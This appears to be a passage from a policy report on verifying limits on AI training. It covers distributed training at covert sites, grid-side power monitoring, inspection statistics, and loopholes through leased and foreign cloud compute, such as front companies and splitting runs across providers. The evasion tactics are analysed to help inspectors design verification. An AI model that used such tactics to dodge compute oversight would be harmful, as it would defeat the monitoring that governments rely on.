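Rules based on cluster size alone evidently cannot enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since two unregistered sites could exceed it. Higher targets are much less attractive, because going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP costs about 120 times as much but produces a model equivalent to one trained with only about three times the compute. Rahman points out that the quality figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

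Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. The table does not strongly support this. Even the $3.8 billion project reaches only the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what GPT-4 used in 2023, although better algorithms would produce a more capable model with the same compute.

Some of the middle rows also use chips with more memory than the amended MIRI limit allows. Rahman estimates that the memory limit raises the cost of a 10^25 run by about half and requires roughly five times as many sites for a model of equal quality.

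The simulator is least reliable at the top of the table. Its main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolates from these to up to 250 times more copies. The simulator also assumes the project never runs out of fresh training data. The two-year duration is generous too, because a long project is more likely to be discovered, but even six-month runs would comfortably exceed the lower thresholds.

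### The largest runs so far

Public experiments in distributed training have quickly moved to larger models. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, reported that the start-up Prime Intellect had released a 10-billion-parameter model trained across separate sites and had begun work on a 32-billion-parameter one. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a 40-billion-parameter run as the largest distributed pre-training run at the time. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links, and that it was broadly competitive with similar models trained in data centres.

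According to Rahman, Covenant-72B was the largest published training run using methods derived from DiLoCo as of May 2026. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI draft's ceiling and 1/44 of the estimate for GPT-4. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections caused little delay at that scale.

In July, *Agora* (2026) reported a smaller run in which 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards at home, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. They joined and left as they liked. The run was 63% as efficient as a data centre with H100s, and the model was almost as good as one trained centrally.

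These runs show that the basic method works outside simulations, but not the most that a rich organisation could do, because a covert project would not have to recruit volunteers. Researchers are also working to reduce the loss of quality from averaging many copies, the biggest obstacle in Rahman's model. *SPICE* (November 2026) found that sites with slow connections do better if they exchange small parts of their updates with many others rather than larger parts with a few. This limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

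Chip accounting is unlikely to expose a project of this kind. Rahman's 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s, well within the margin of error of any public count of the world's chips. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very ineffective. A site may need less than 40 megabits per second, less than an average American home connection can carry, and encryption hides the content. Monitoring electricity use is more promising than either method.

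### A small site on its own meter

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examined whether inspectors could find such sites in the United States through the power grid. An H100 in a working server uses about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the processors, fans and power supplies. Sixteen use about 16 kilowatts, and cooling adds around 60%, so the site draws about 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses about as much power as 20 homes, day and night.

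That practically rules out a residential meter. It also makes a site on its own commercial meter stand out, because most businesses close at night. Utilities describe this pattern with the load factor:

**load factor = average power ÷ peak power**

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that trains continuously is close to 1. Running only half the time would make it look more like a business but would also halve its output, so the project would need twice as many sites.

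About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Of the 796 measured buildings using more than 50 kilowatts that Parshall looked at, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share of 0.8% held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,500 buildings to check. But the sample is mostly university and public buildings and leaves out the 25-to-50-kilowatt range, where a 16-chip site would fall, so the true number could be quite different.

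Most American commercial meters already record power use every 15 minutes or hour, which is enough for this test. Parshall also tried to detect sites from further up the grid, by adding the power use of real training jobs to power recordings from the California Institute of Technology's campus. At the main meter of one building, the program detected a 16-chip site switching on in at least 98% of trials. At a meter carrying about twenty times as much power, the total load varied so much that the program did no better than chance.

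False alarms are an even bigger problem for a national search. Parshall set a second test, which looks for the rhythm of training, to raise about one false alarm a day on each line. American substations have 200,000 outgoing lines, so that rate would produce 6 million false alarms a month. For now, inspectors would do better with ordinary meter readings.

### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

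A small site is much harder to notice inside a factory or office block that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that meter data would reveal a site using more than 20% of its host's electricity, but not a smaller one. To stay hidden, a 16-chip site therefore needs a host that averages at least 128 kilowatts, and the United States has about 235,000 such hosts. Inspectors would have to choose some at random and visit them.

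They need to find only one site to expose the project. If inspectors visit *k* of *N* possible hosts, each covert site has a chance of 1 − *k*/*N* of escaping. With *n* covert sites:

**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n**

Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 131 such sites two years, if each had a connection of 1 gigabit per second and enough memory. Suppose inspectors visit 5,300 of the 235,000 hosts in that time, or about 2.26%. Each site then has a 97.74% chance of escaping inspection, so the chance that all 131 escape is 0.9774^131, or about 5%. About 2,650 inspections a year would therefore give a 95% chance of finding at least one site. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 a year.

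The number of inspections depends heavily on the size of the run:

| Training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year if the site size is known | Inspections a year if sites could be any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The last column is more realistic, because inspectors would probably not know how large the sites were. Small sites could sit inside much larger hosts, so the inspections have to cover every combination of site and host size. All the figures are for a 95% chance of discovery within two years. The required chance is a political choice that depends on what would deter the other side. For a 10^26 run with sites of unknown size, raising the chance to 99% would take about 9,800 inspections a year instead of 6,700.

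### Why more sites can help the inspector

When there are many covert sites, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly three times the number of possible hosts divided by the number of covert sites. A run ten times larger needs ten times as many sites among the same hosts, so inspectors need about a tenth as many visits. Using four times as many sites to finish in six months would not help the project avoid detection, because inspectors making the same number of visits per year would be just as likely to find a site.

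Smaller sites can be hidden in more buildings. A 10^27 FLOP training run could use 12 sites with 2,048 chips each, but fewer than a thousand buildings in the United States use enough power to conceal a site of that size, so inspectors would need only 77 visits a year. Splitting the same run across 1,313 small sites raises the number of visits to about 270, a modest gain for a project that needs more than a hundred times as many buildings.

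The memory limit can turn this gain into a loss. If each 16-chip site stays within 1,280 GB of memory, the same run needs 33,838 sites by Parshall's calculation. That is one in seven of all possible hosts, so ten random inspections a year would probably find at least one of the sites. In the 10^26 case, the limit raises the number of sites from 131 to 298.

That last figure is far below Rahman's 4,706 sites for 10^26 FLOP, even though Parshall started from Rahman's simulator. Parshall assumed a connection ten times faster and changed how the simulator calculates the loss from averaging many copies. If Rahman's figure is closer to the truth, about 75 inspections a year would be enough. Better training methods could not reduce the number of sites much below Parshall's estimate, because the project would need 124 sites even if splitting the training caused no losses.

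More sites also mean more people who might talk. Parshall expects each site to need a technician about once a year, so one or two people could maintain 131 sites if they were close together. But electricians, internet installers and the hosts' own staff might also notice unusual equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Finding one site could also lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman recommends coordinating visits to suspected sites, since training with some newer methods can continue after a few sites are lost.

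### How far the inspection numbers can be trusted

For the main figures, Parshall assumes that inspectors always recognise a covert site when they visit its host. If they miss half of the covert sites they visit, they need twice as many visits to find a project with many sites. They need more than four times as many to find a project with only one site, because they have to return to hosts they have already checked. The increase may be even larger, since inspectors who miss a well-hidden site on the first visit will probably miss it again on the second.

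The 20% rule is also optimistic about what an inspector can detect. Parshall tested a very simple screen that flags a meter if its monthly energy use rises by at least a fifth and stays up for six months. The screen missed 17 to 26% of sites that used more than 20% of their host's power. There are several times as many of these smaller hosts as large ones, so adding the missed cases almost doubles the number of random inspections needed. Better analysis of meter data could reduce the number of missed sites.

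If both problems are combined, finding a 10^26 run spread across 16-chip sites of known size would require about 10,000 inspections a year, and finding a 10^25 run would require more than 90,000. The first number still looks manageable for a country that wants to find the run, but the second probably isn't unless inspectors have other information to narrow the search.

More efficient chips will make the search harder too. Parshall estimates that some newer hardware could provide 16 H100e for about 15 kilowatts, including cooling, instead of 26. Such a site would fit within the electricity supply of smaller businesses, which are more numerous.

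The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. These would not appear in grid data, so inspectors would have to look for fuel deliveries or the generators themselves. The analysis also covers only the United States. A country with more heavy industry could have many more possible hosts, and a country with older meters would have less data on them.

### What power theft in British Columbia shows

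Utilities have looked for hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in the Canadian province of British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall used police records to estimate that lighting at a typical site drew 20 to 32 kilowatts, which would mean 3,000 to 4,800 sites. Ventilation and cooling would have raised each site's draw, so there may have been only 1,200 to 1,700 sites.

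The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and analysed their readings. It later used about 9,000 measurement points to compare the power entering each local line with the total on the customers' meters. A gap suggested theft, and field investigators looked for the exact location. BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%. Before the programme, it had recorded only about 430 to 594 cases a year, perhaps a tenth of the sites.

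This is good evidence that a utility can find thousands of hidden loads about as large as a 16-chip cluster. However, comparing lines with meters explains only part of the fall in theft, which began in 2012, because BC Hydro did not start adding the line data until late 2014. The method also detects only power that nobody pays for. A covert AI site that paid its bill would create no gap between the line and meter readings, and the power used by a site behind a large customer's meter would be included in that customer's normal bill.

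A utility can carry out inspections in large numbers. Parshall cites the Spanish company Endesa, which carried out about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. These were targeted checks for theft, and searching a factory for computers is probably harder.

China's experience with bitcoin mining is less encouraging. In 2021 the government banned mining and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. Data from Cambridge researchers put China's share of the world's bitcoin mining at almost nothing that August but 22% in September, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of substantial underground mining. The search had only begun, but the government controlled the grid and wanted to find the miners.

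### When the suspect runs the grid

A government running the covert project itself could change the meter readings before foreign inspectors saw them, or leave some buildings off the list of possible hosts. So Parshall's results apply only where inspectors can trust the grid data. The inspectors could ask to install their own meters, but would then need access to much of the country's electricity network.

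Random inspections also depend on inspectors being able to choose any site. Suppose 100 of the 131 sites are in military facilities that inspectors may not enter. Inspectors could then find only the other 31, and would need nearly 11,000 inspections a year, instead of 2,650, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If all 131 are in such facilities, inspections elsewhere will find none.

Even 2,650 visits would be far more than rival states have accepted. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Eighteen random visits a year among 235,000 hosts would have a 2% chance of finding a 131-site project within two years, and an 18% chance of finding one with 1,313 sites.

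Inspectors dealing with a state would therefore need leads from intelligence or chip records to decide where to go. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, and a chip registry with location checks as moderately effective against states. The registry would help only with chips it covered, and the small projects that random inspections are most likely to miss need very few chips. Parshall's 13 sites for 10^25 FLOP would hold 208 H100s in total.

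## Whether leased or foreign compute escapes a declaration

A developer can train an undeclared model without hiding a data centre by using someone else's. Cloud companies rent out AI chips in data centres with known addresses and ordinary electricity bills. An inspector could trace every chip in one of these data centres back to the factory and still not know who is using the chips.

### One cluster, several countries

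In the simplest case, a developer rents chips from a cloud company in its own name but declares only the chips it owns. The cloud company knows who the customer is, but the inspector doesn't. A subsidiary or partner abroad may instead do the training in its own name. More deceptively, the developer may rent through a front company to keep its own name out of the provider's records. The training may also take place in a state that has not joined the agreement, where nobody has to answer an inspector's questions.

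A chip can be invoiced in Singapore, installed in Malaysia and used by someone in Shanghai, and a register of chip locations would contain only the Malaysian address. In early 2025, Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue. But *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, quotes Nvidia as saying that most of the related shipments went elsewhere and that those to Singapore itself were "insignificant".

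Distance is not much of an obstacle to training abroad either. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference works better close to its users, while location matters far less for training.

### Megaspeed

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. According to C4ADS, it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) describes company filings that show only part of the ownership chain. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, owns all of Megaspeed, and the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both.

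Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, yet its cash-flow statement reportedly shows only $844,555 spent on investments that year. Leases or supplier credit could explain the difference, but an inspector would still want to know who financed the assets of a company that had no revenue the year before.

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, as Pereira reports in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them advanced chips. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the six as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies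 would divert chips to unauthorised users, but it did not say that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

*Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) relays a claim that more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips went to Chinese firms through Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Indonesian officials who searched one subsidiary found server racks without their GPUs. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed advanced Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. That link does not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

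Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Nvidia earlier denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, and now says it has identified substantially all the GPUs.

A census would help to settle whether Megaspeed's chips went to China, but it would not show who had used the chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Until the United States announced a new rule on 16 November 2026, it was not illegal for data centres there to sell computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate included 111,000 H100e from the Megaspeed case, which could perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over four months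 at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision. If China had promised to pause, inspectors could find all of these chips in the right place and still not know whether a Chinese developer had used them for training.

### Chips sold to Chinese companies abroad

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, addressed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026). The guidance confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo.

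BIS presented this as a clarification of a requirement dating from November 2023. In January 2025 the government had added the requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of controls covering most of the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new parts, and some exporters were then unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in the following year. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relays a claim of hundreds of thousands. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies interprets the guidance as evidence that American firms had made illicit sales, but calls the number of chips unclear. BIS did not say that any exporter had broken the law.

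An inspector could use the ownership test, because it treats a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. But the guidance covers the supply of chips, and a company that rents computing time receives none. The guidance also lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already have until further notice, without defining the term. According to FDD, the guidance gives chip producers no new duty to check where their orders end up. Any chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during the confusion may therefore still be in use.

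### How the Chinese military bought computing time

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) analyses more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Many of the purchases it describes were hardware, including a cluster of 474 servers for about $55 million, but in one contract the military's Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to pay the company Paratera 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for hours of GPU time.

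Under this arrangement, the chips stay in a commercial data centre in China and the military sends its computing jobs there, so customs officers have no shipment to intercept. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia or other American companies knew about the transactions in its records.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $2.8 million would buy 1.4 million hours on H100s. That is enough for about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, four times the ceiling on training in the MIRI draft agreement. The military could have used the hours for any kind of computing, so the contract does not show that it trained a model. But the military could accurately declare every chip it owned and still leave out the computing time it bought from Paratera.

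### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud company needs some information about its customers to bill them and keep its machines running, but it usually knows much less about why they want the chips.

| Subject | What the provider normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The name on the contract and the source of payment | Who owns or directs the customer |
| Size | The type and number of chips, and for how long | What the customer rents from other providers |
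| Activity | Power use and the amount of traffic between chips | The code and data, if the customer controls the machines |
| Result | How much data leaves the data centre | Whether the data includes a trained model, and who receives it |

The bill alone lets an inspector estimate the most training a customer could have done, because it shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, this allows about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. The provider can calculate this without reading any of the customer's code.

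A compute provider cannot tell from the bill whether a customer trained a model or ran an existing one. The power-meter test that Kimpson and colleagues developed might help, and a provider could measure power use in its own building without asking a foreign government for access. The test would be harder to apply if many customers shared the building, because the meter would record their combined power use.

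### Who has to check the customer's identity

"Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their customers are. Governments have started to apply the idea to compute, but their rules are inconsistent.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also included requirements for foreign resellers, which matter because a developer may rent chips from a company that is renting them from someone else. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

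The export rules contain some related checks. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train certain advanced models for a company with a parent in a restricted country. A January 2026 BIS rule made some chip exports conditional on the recipient screening its remote users. Applicants for those licences must also list any remote users located in China, Russia or several other countries, or with an ultimate parent there.

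At that time BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. That month the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

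The Commerce Department went ahead with its own rule on 16 November. Ang reports that large data centres anywhere in the world will need a licence to offer computing power to companies based in China. Garekar explains that data centres in Singapore will have to check who directly or indirectly owns their clients, with a narrow exemption for online retailers and social media companies. The rule takes effect 90 days after its official publication, so no earlier than mid-February 2027.

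This is the closest thing to a worldwide customer-identity rule for large compute rentals, but its purpose is to keep computing power from China. An American developer that paused training at home and rented a cluster in Malaysia would pass the ownership check because its parent company is American, so China could hardly rely on such a rule to verify American restraint.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, but it does not require the cloud company to report the rental. The Act also applies mainly to models that developers put on the European market, so it would probably miss a secret model that was never offered there.

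Chinese law has long required companies to check the real names of users of many online services, and Chinese cloud companies ask customers for identification. Those checks were not designed to measure training runs. The records are also available to the Chinese authorities but not to foreign inspectors, which is a serious weakness if the Chinese state is being inspected.

### When several providers share the work

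Identity checks are weaker if each provider counts only what a customer rents from it. Suppose cloud companies must report any customer whose rentals in a year would support 10^26 FLOP. A developer that needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP could rent equally from five companies, using 4 × 10^25 at each, and none would have to report it. Splitting a run this way wastes some compute, though far less with five large clusters than with hundreds of small ones.

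Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would help, because the same developer would need at least 200 providers to stay below it. But a customer can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year with 40 H100s, for about $700,000, so the authorities would receive reports on many honest businesses. They would need to process the reports automatically and investigate only the unusual ones.

Someone also has to total a developer's rentals across providers. This is easy if five providers report the same customer to one authority. But if the developer rents through five front companies, the authority sees five unrelated customers unless it knows who owns or pays them. A blacklist does little to catch new front companies. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) observes that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies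 they use.

Using more providers carries a risk for the developer, since any one of them may become suspicious. If each has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting a front company, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Detection of this kind requires providers to look for suspicious customers even when a rental falls below the reporting threshold.

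### Matching the records

An inspector can compare the customer's account of a lease with the provider's. Developers would declare the compute they rent as well as the compute they own, and providers would report all large rentals. If a provider reports renting 50,000 chips to a company that has declared none, the inspector has a discrepancy to investigate. Baker and colleagues proposed requiring providers to report violations, but a provider often can't tell whether a rental is a violation. It would not have to make that judgment if it routinely reported customers and chip-hours instead.

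Declarations would also have to cover affiliates, and deciding which ones count is difficult. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A threshold of one half is easy to apply but misses a partner in which the developer holds 40%, or one that it controls by contract. A declaration of restraint could instead cover any training that the developer pays for, directs or receives the results of. This definition is harder to check, but under it a developer that left out training done through such a partner would be making a false declaration.

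Foreign providers will usually report only if their own government requires or permits it. Brookings notes that data centres abroad operate under local law and that host governments may have the power to make companies disclose data. A host can use that power to help inspectors, but its laws may prevent a provider from sending customer records abroad. A general promise to cooperate would therefore not be enough. The host would need to authorise the reports and let inspectors check them at the data centre.

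Singapore's government says it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", though it does act against fraud under its own laws. That objection would not apply to an agreement Singapore joined. Responding to the November rule, Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told CNBC that the country would scrutinise data centres more closely because it did not want to become a hub for moving American chips to China.

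Countries that refuse to join an agreement are harder to influence. Garekar reports that the United States could impose wider trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule. Members of the agreement could also stop supplying new chips to countries that refuse to join, but those countries could go on renting out the chips they already had.

### A pause at home and training abroad

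Suppose a developer declares 300,000 H100e at home and promises to use them only to serve customers. It also owns 40% of a research firm in a second country. The research firm rents 50,000 H100s from a cloud company in a third country for six months, enough for about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental costs about $440 million.

| Record | What the inspector finds | What it reveals |
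|---|---|---|
| Logs and power readings from the declared clusters | Only customer service, as promised | Nothing about the training abroad |
| Chip registry | All 50,000 chips at the cloud company's address | No missing chips |
| Satellite images | A working data centre that was already known | Nothing unusual |
| Cloud company's customer file | A six-month rental by the research firm | A large job, but not the developer's role |
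| Research firm's shareholder register | The developer's 40% stake | A connection between the two companies |
| Research firm's accounts | Revenue of $20 million and a bill of $440 million | That someone else probably paid |
| Developer's accounts | A loan to the research firm of about the same amount | The likely source of the money |

The customer file matters most because it is the only record that shows the job. The shareholder register and the accounts connect the job to the developer. None of these records proves that the research firm trained a model, but together they would justify demanding the training logs and interviewing staff at both companies.

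If the cloud company's country is outside the agreement, the inspector may never see the customer file. The loan would still appear in the developer's accounts, where an auditor could ask what it was for. If the developer supplied engineers or code instead of money, the inspector would depend on staff willing to talk or on the new model appearing in the declared clusters.

A government that ran such a project through a friendly host could also keep the accounts closed. Inspectors could then at least use chipmakers' delivery records to estimate how many chips the host had, and so how large the project could be. They would need intelligence sources to find out who was using the chips.

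## How far a hidden project could get

The danger of a covert project depends on what its chips could train. A project with 20,000 H100e would need years for a training run that one with 660,000 could finish in weeks.

### From chips to training runs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models, but outsiders estimate that the largest runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4. If the largest runs of 2026 are four times bigger, they take about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but that is only a guess.

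At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, hidden stocks of three sizes would need the following times:

| Hidden stock | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | Largest runs of 2025 (5 × 10^26) | 10^27 FLOP | Guess for 2026 (2 × 10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100e | 30 days | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 6 days | 5 months | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| 660,000 H100e | 22 hours | 22 days | 44 days | 88 days |

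Training at 8-bit precision would halve these times, and spreading the chips across sites would lengthen them. At the 37% efficiency of Rahman's 34-site scenario, 100,000 H100e would take more than two years to match a 10^27 FLOP run done in a single cluster.

The largest stock in the table is Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Those chips were then about 3% of the world's AI compute, comparable to what the American lab xAI had. World capacity has more than doubled since, so the same chips are now little more than 1% of the total.

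Those chips probably belong to many different owners, and a training run needs them under one owner. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one lab to match American capabilities. An inspector might worry more about 100,000 chips in a single covert project than about 660,000 spread across hundreds of companies. A government could requisition the scattered chips, but the companies that lost them would know about it.

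### Why one training run understates the need

Before a large training run, a developer runs many smaller experiments to find out which design changes help. It also uses existing models to write and check training data. After the main run, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. These attempts also take compute.

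Suppose a project can spare only 20% of its compute for the main run and needs the rest for this other work. The 660,000 H100e would then take about seven months to complete a 10^27 FLOP run, instead of 44 days. The 100,000 H100e would take four years, and the 20,000 H100e would take about 20 years.

The 20% figure is invented, and a project that follows others could need fewer experiments because it can copy what they have already tried. Some of the work might not need hidden chips, since generating training data is a form of inference, which declared clusters may be allowed to do. An inspector therefore has to check where the declared clusters' output goes as well as what they are running.

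### Plan A's estimate

The AI Futures Project has modelled how much compute a covert project could get and how quickly it would progress. The model assumes that China competently diverts chips for a year before a deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A competently. Under these assumptions, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

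With about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, a hidden project would have between 200,000 and 2.8 million, or 0.1% to 1.4% of the total. The median estimate at around the time of publication was 1.5 million, before any allowance for inspectors finding the chips later. The branch of the scenario in which China cheats uses a smaller figure, about 500,000 (0.25%). The untraced 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten describes is slightly above the top of the range, so close to a worst case.

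Even 500,000 H100e could perform 2 × 10^27 FLOP in less than four months. But in that branch, the covert project is not expected to surpass top human experts until about 2043, or to reach superintelligence until about 2044. In the scenario's unrestrained race, superintelligence arrives in 2031.

The gap arises because the covert project has to do research as well as training, with about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress has this form:

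**growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty of finding further improvements**

The difficulty rises as researchers use up the easier ideas. Once AI systems do most of the research, effort depends mainly on compute for experiments, because there is no shortage of researchers. *Plan A*'s suggestions for further work give the resulting estimate: with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion goes six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8). Extending this to other ratios gives:

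**slowdown = 6^(log10 of the compute ratio)**

A project with a thirtieth of the compute would be slower by a factor of 6^1.48, or about 14. It would need about 14 years to do one year of a leading lab's work, which roughly fits the scenario's dates. Replacing the 6 with 3.5 gives about 6 years, and replacing it with 8 gives about 22.

A small project also could not easily use the declared models for its research, because under Plan A inspectors would monitor how people use them. Its chips would wear out too. If 10% failed each year and the project could not replace them, it would have 35% left after ten years. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding the project each year, it would have only a 23% chance of staying hidden for 14 years.

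The AI Futures Project estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project builds AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. But it also sees about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously degrade by then. Low odds of success might not deter a government that wants a hidden project as insurance against that, because chips and staff already in place would be valuable in a renewed race even if they had achieved little in secret.

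The AI Futures Project is uncertain about the slowdown mostly because it doesn't know how fast software is improving now. It also lists two open questions about what a covert project could take from others: whether companies can prevent the theft of model weights, and how much a weaker model can gain from copying a stronger one's answers.

### What a covert project can copy

A new training method may take only a few pages to describe, and under Plan A a covert project could read nearly all of these descriptions. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to steer companies towards improvements that spread less easily, such as huge libraries of training tasks or methods that work only at large scale.

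Epoch AI measures the value of an algorithm by its compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 2 means a developer can get the same result with half the compute. Epoch AI hypothesizes that key algorithmic advances depend on large amounts of compute. If so, a project with 20,000 chips would benefit much less from published research than a lab with millions.

However, nobody knows how little compute would be enough. By a rough estimate, the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, about as many as one H100 at 16-bit precision. With an algorithm as efficient as the brain, 500,000 hidden H100e could in principle do the work of 500,000 people. Researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without achieving that efficiency, which suggests that it is hard.

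A covert project also gets ideas faster when the leading labs produce more of them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and report his view that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If he is right, slowing American labs would also slow a covert Chinese project, unless its own researchers could fill the gap.

Finished models would help a covert project more than ideas would. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and no agreement can recall the copies. A covert project with computing power equal to 20,000 H100 chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit on further training of older models in about three and a half hours.

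A project that stole a frontier model would not have to train one. Plan A would guard against theft by making the connections out of declared data centres so slow that copying the weights would take decades, and by searching people for storage devices as they enter and leave. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each would take about 250 years. These measures protect models only once they are in place, so inspectors would have to assume that a covert project might have any model stolen before then.

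Through distillation, a developer can gain some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing its weights. The developer collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent this, because every customer sees the answers. Companies can limit what the model will help with and watch for unusual patterns of use, but the AI Futures Project wants better ways to estimate how much ability would still leak.

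Hidden chips could also run a capable model as a workforce. A model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of one) needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 per token. At 10% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100e could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies working at 50 tokens a second each. But the copies would also need chips for their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its model, the copies' research would progress much more slowly than one would expect from their number.

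### How a threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, and governments set their compute threshold there. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the requirement would be:

**10^27 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP**

Governments could lower the threshold to match, which would restrict declared projects, but hidden chips would still have become 27 times more useful.

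The rate makes an enormous difference:

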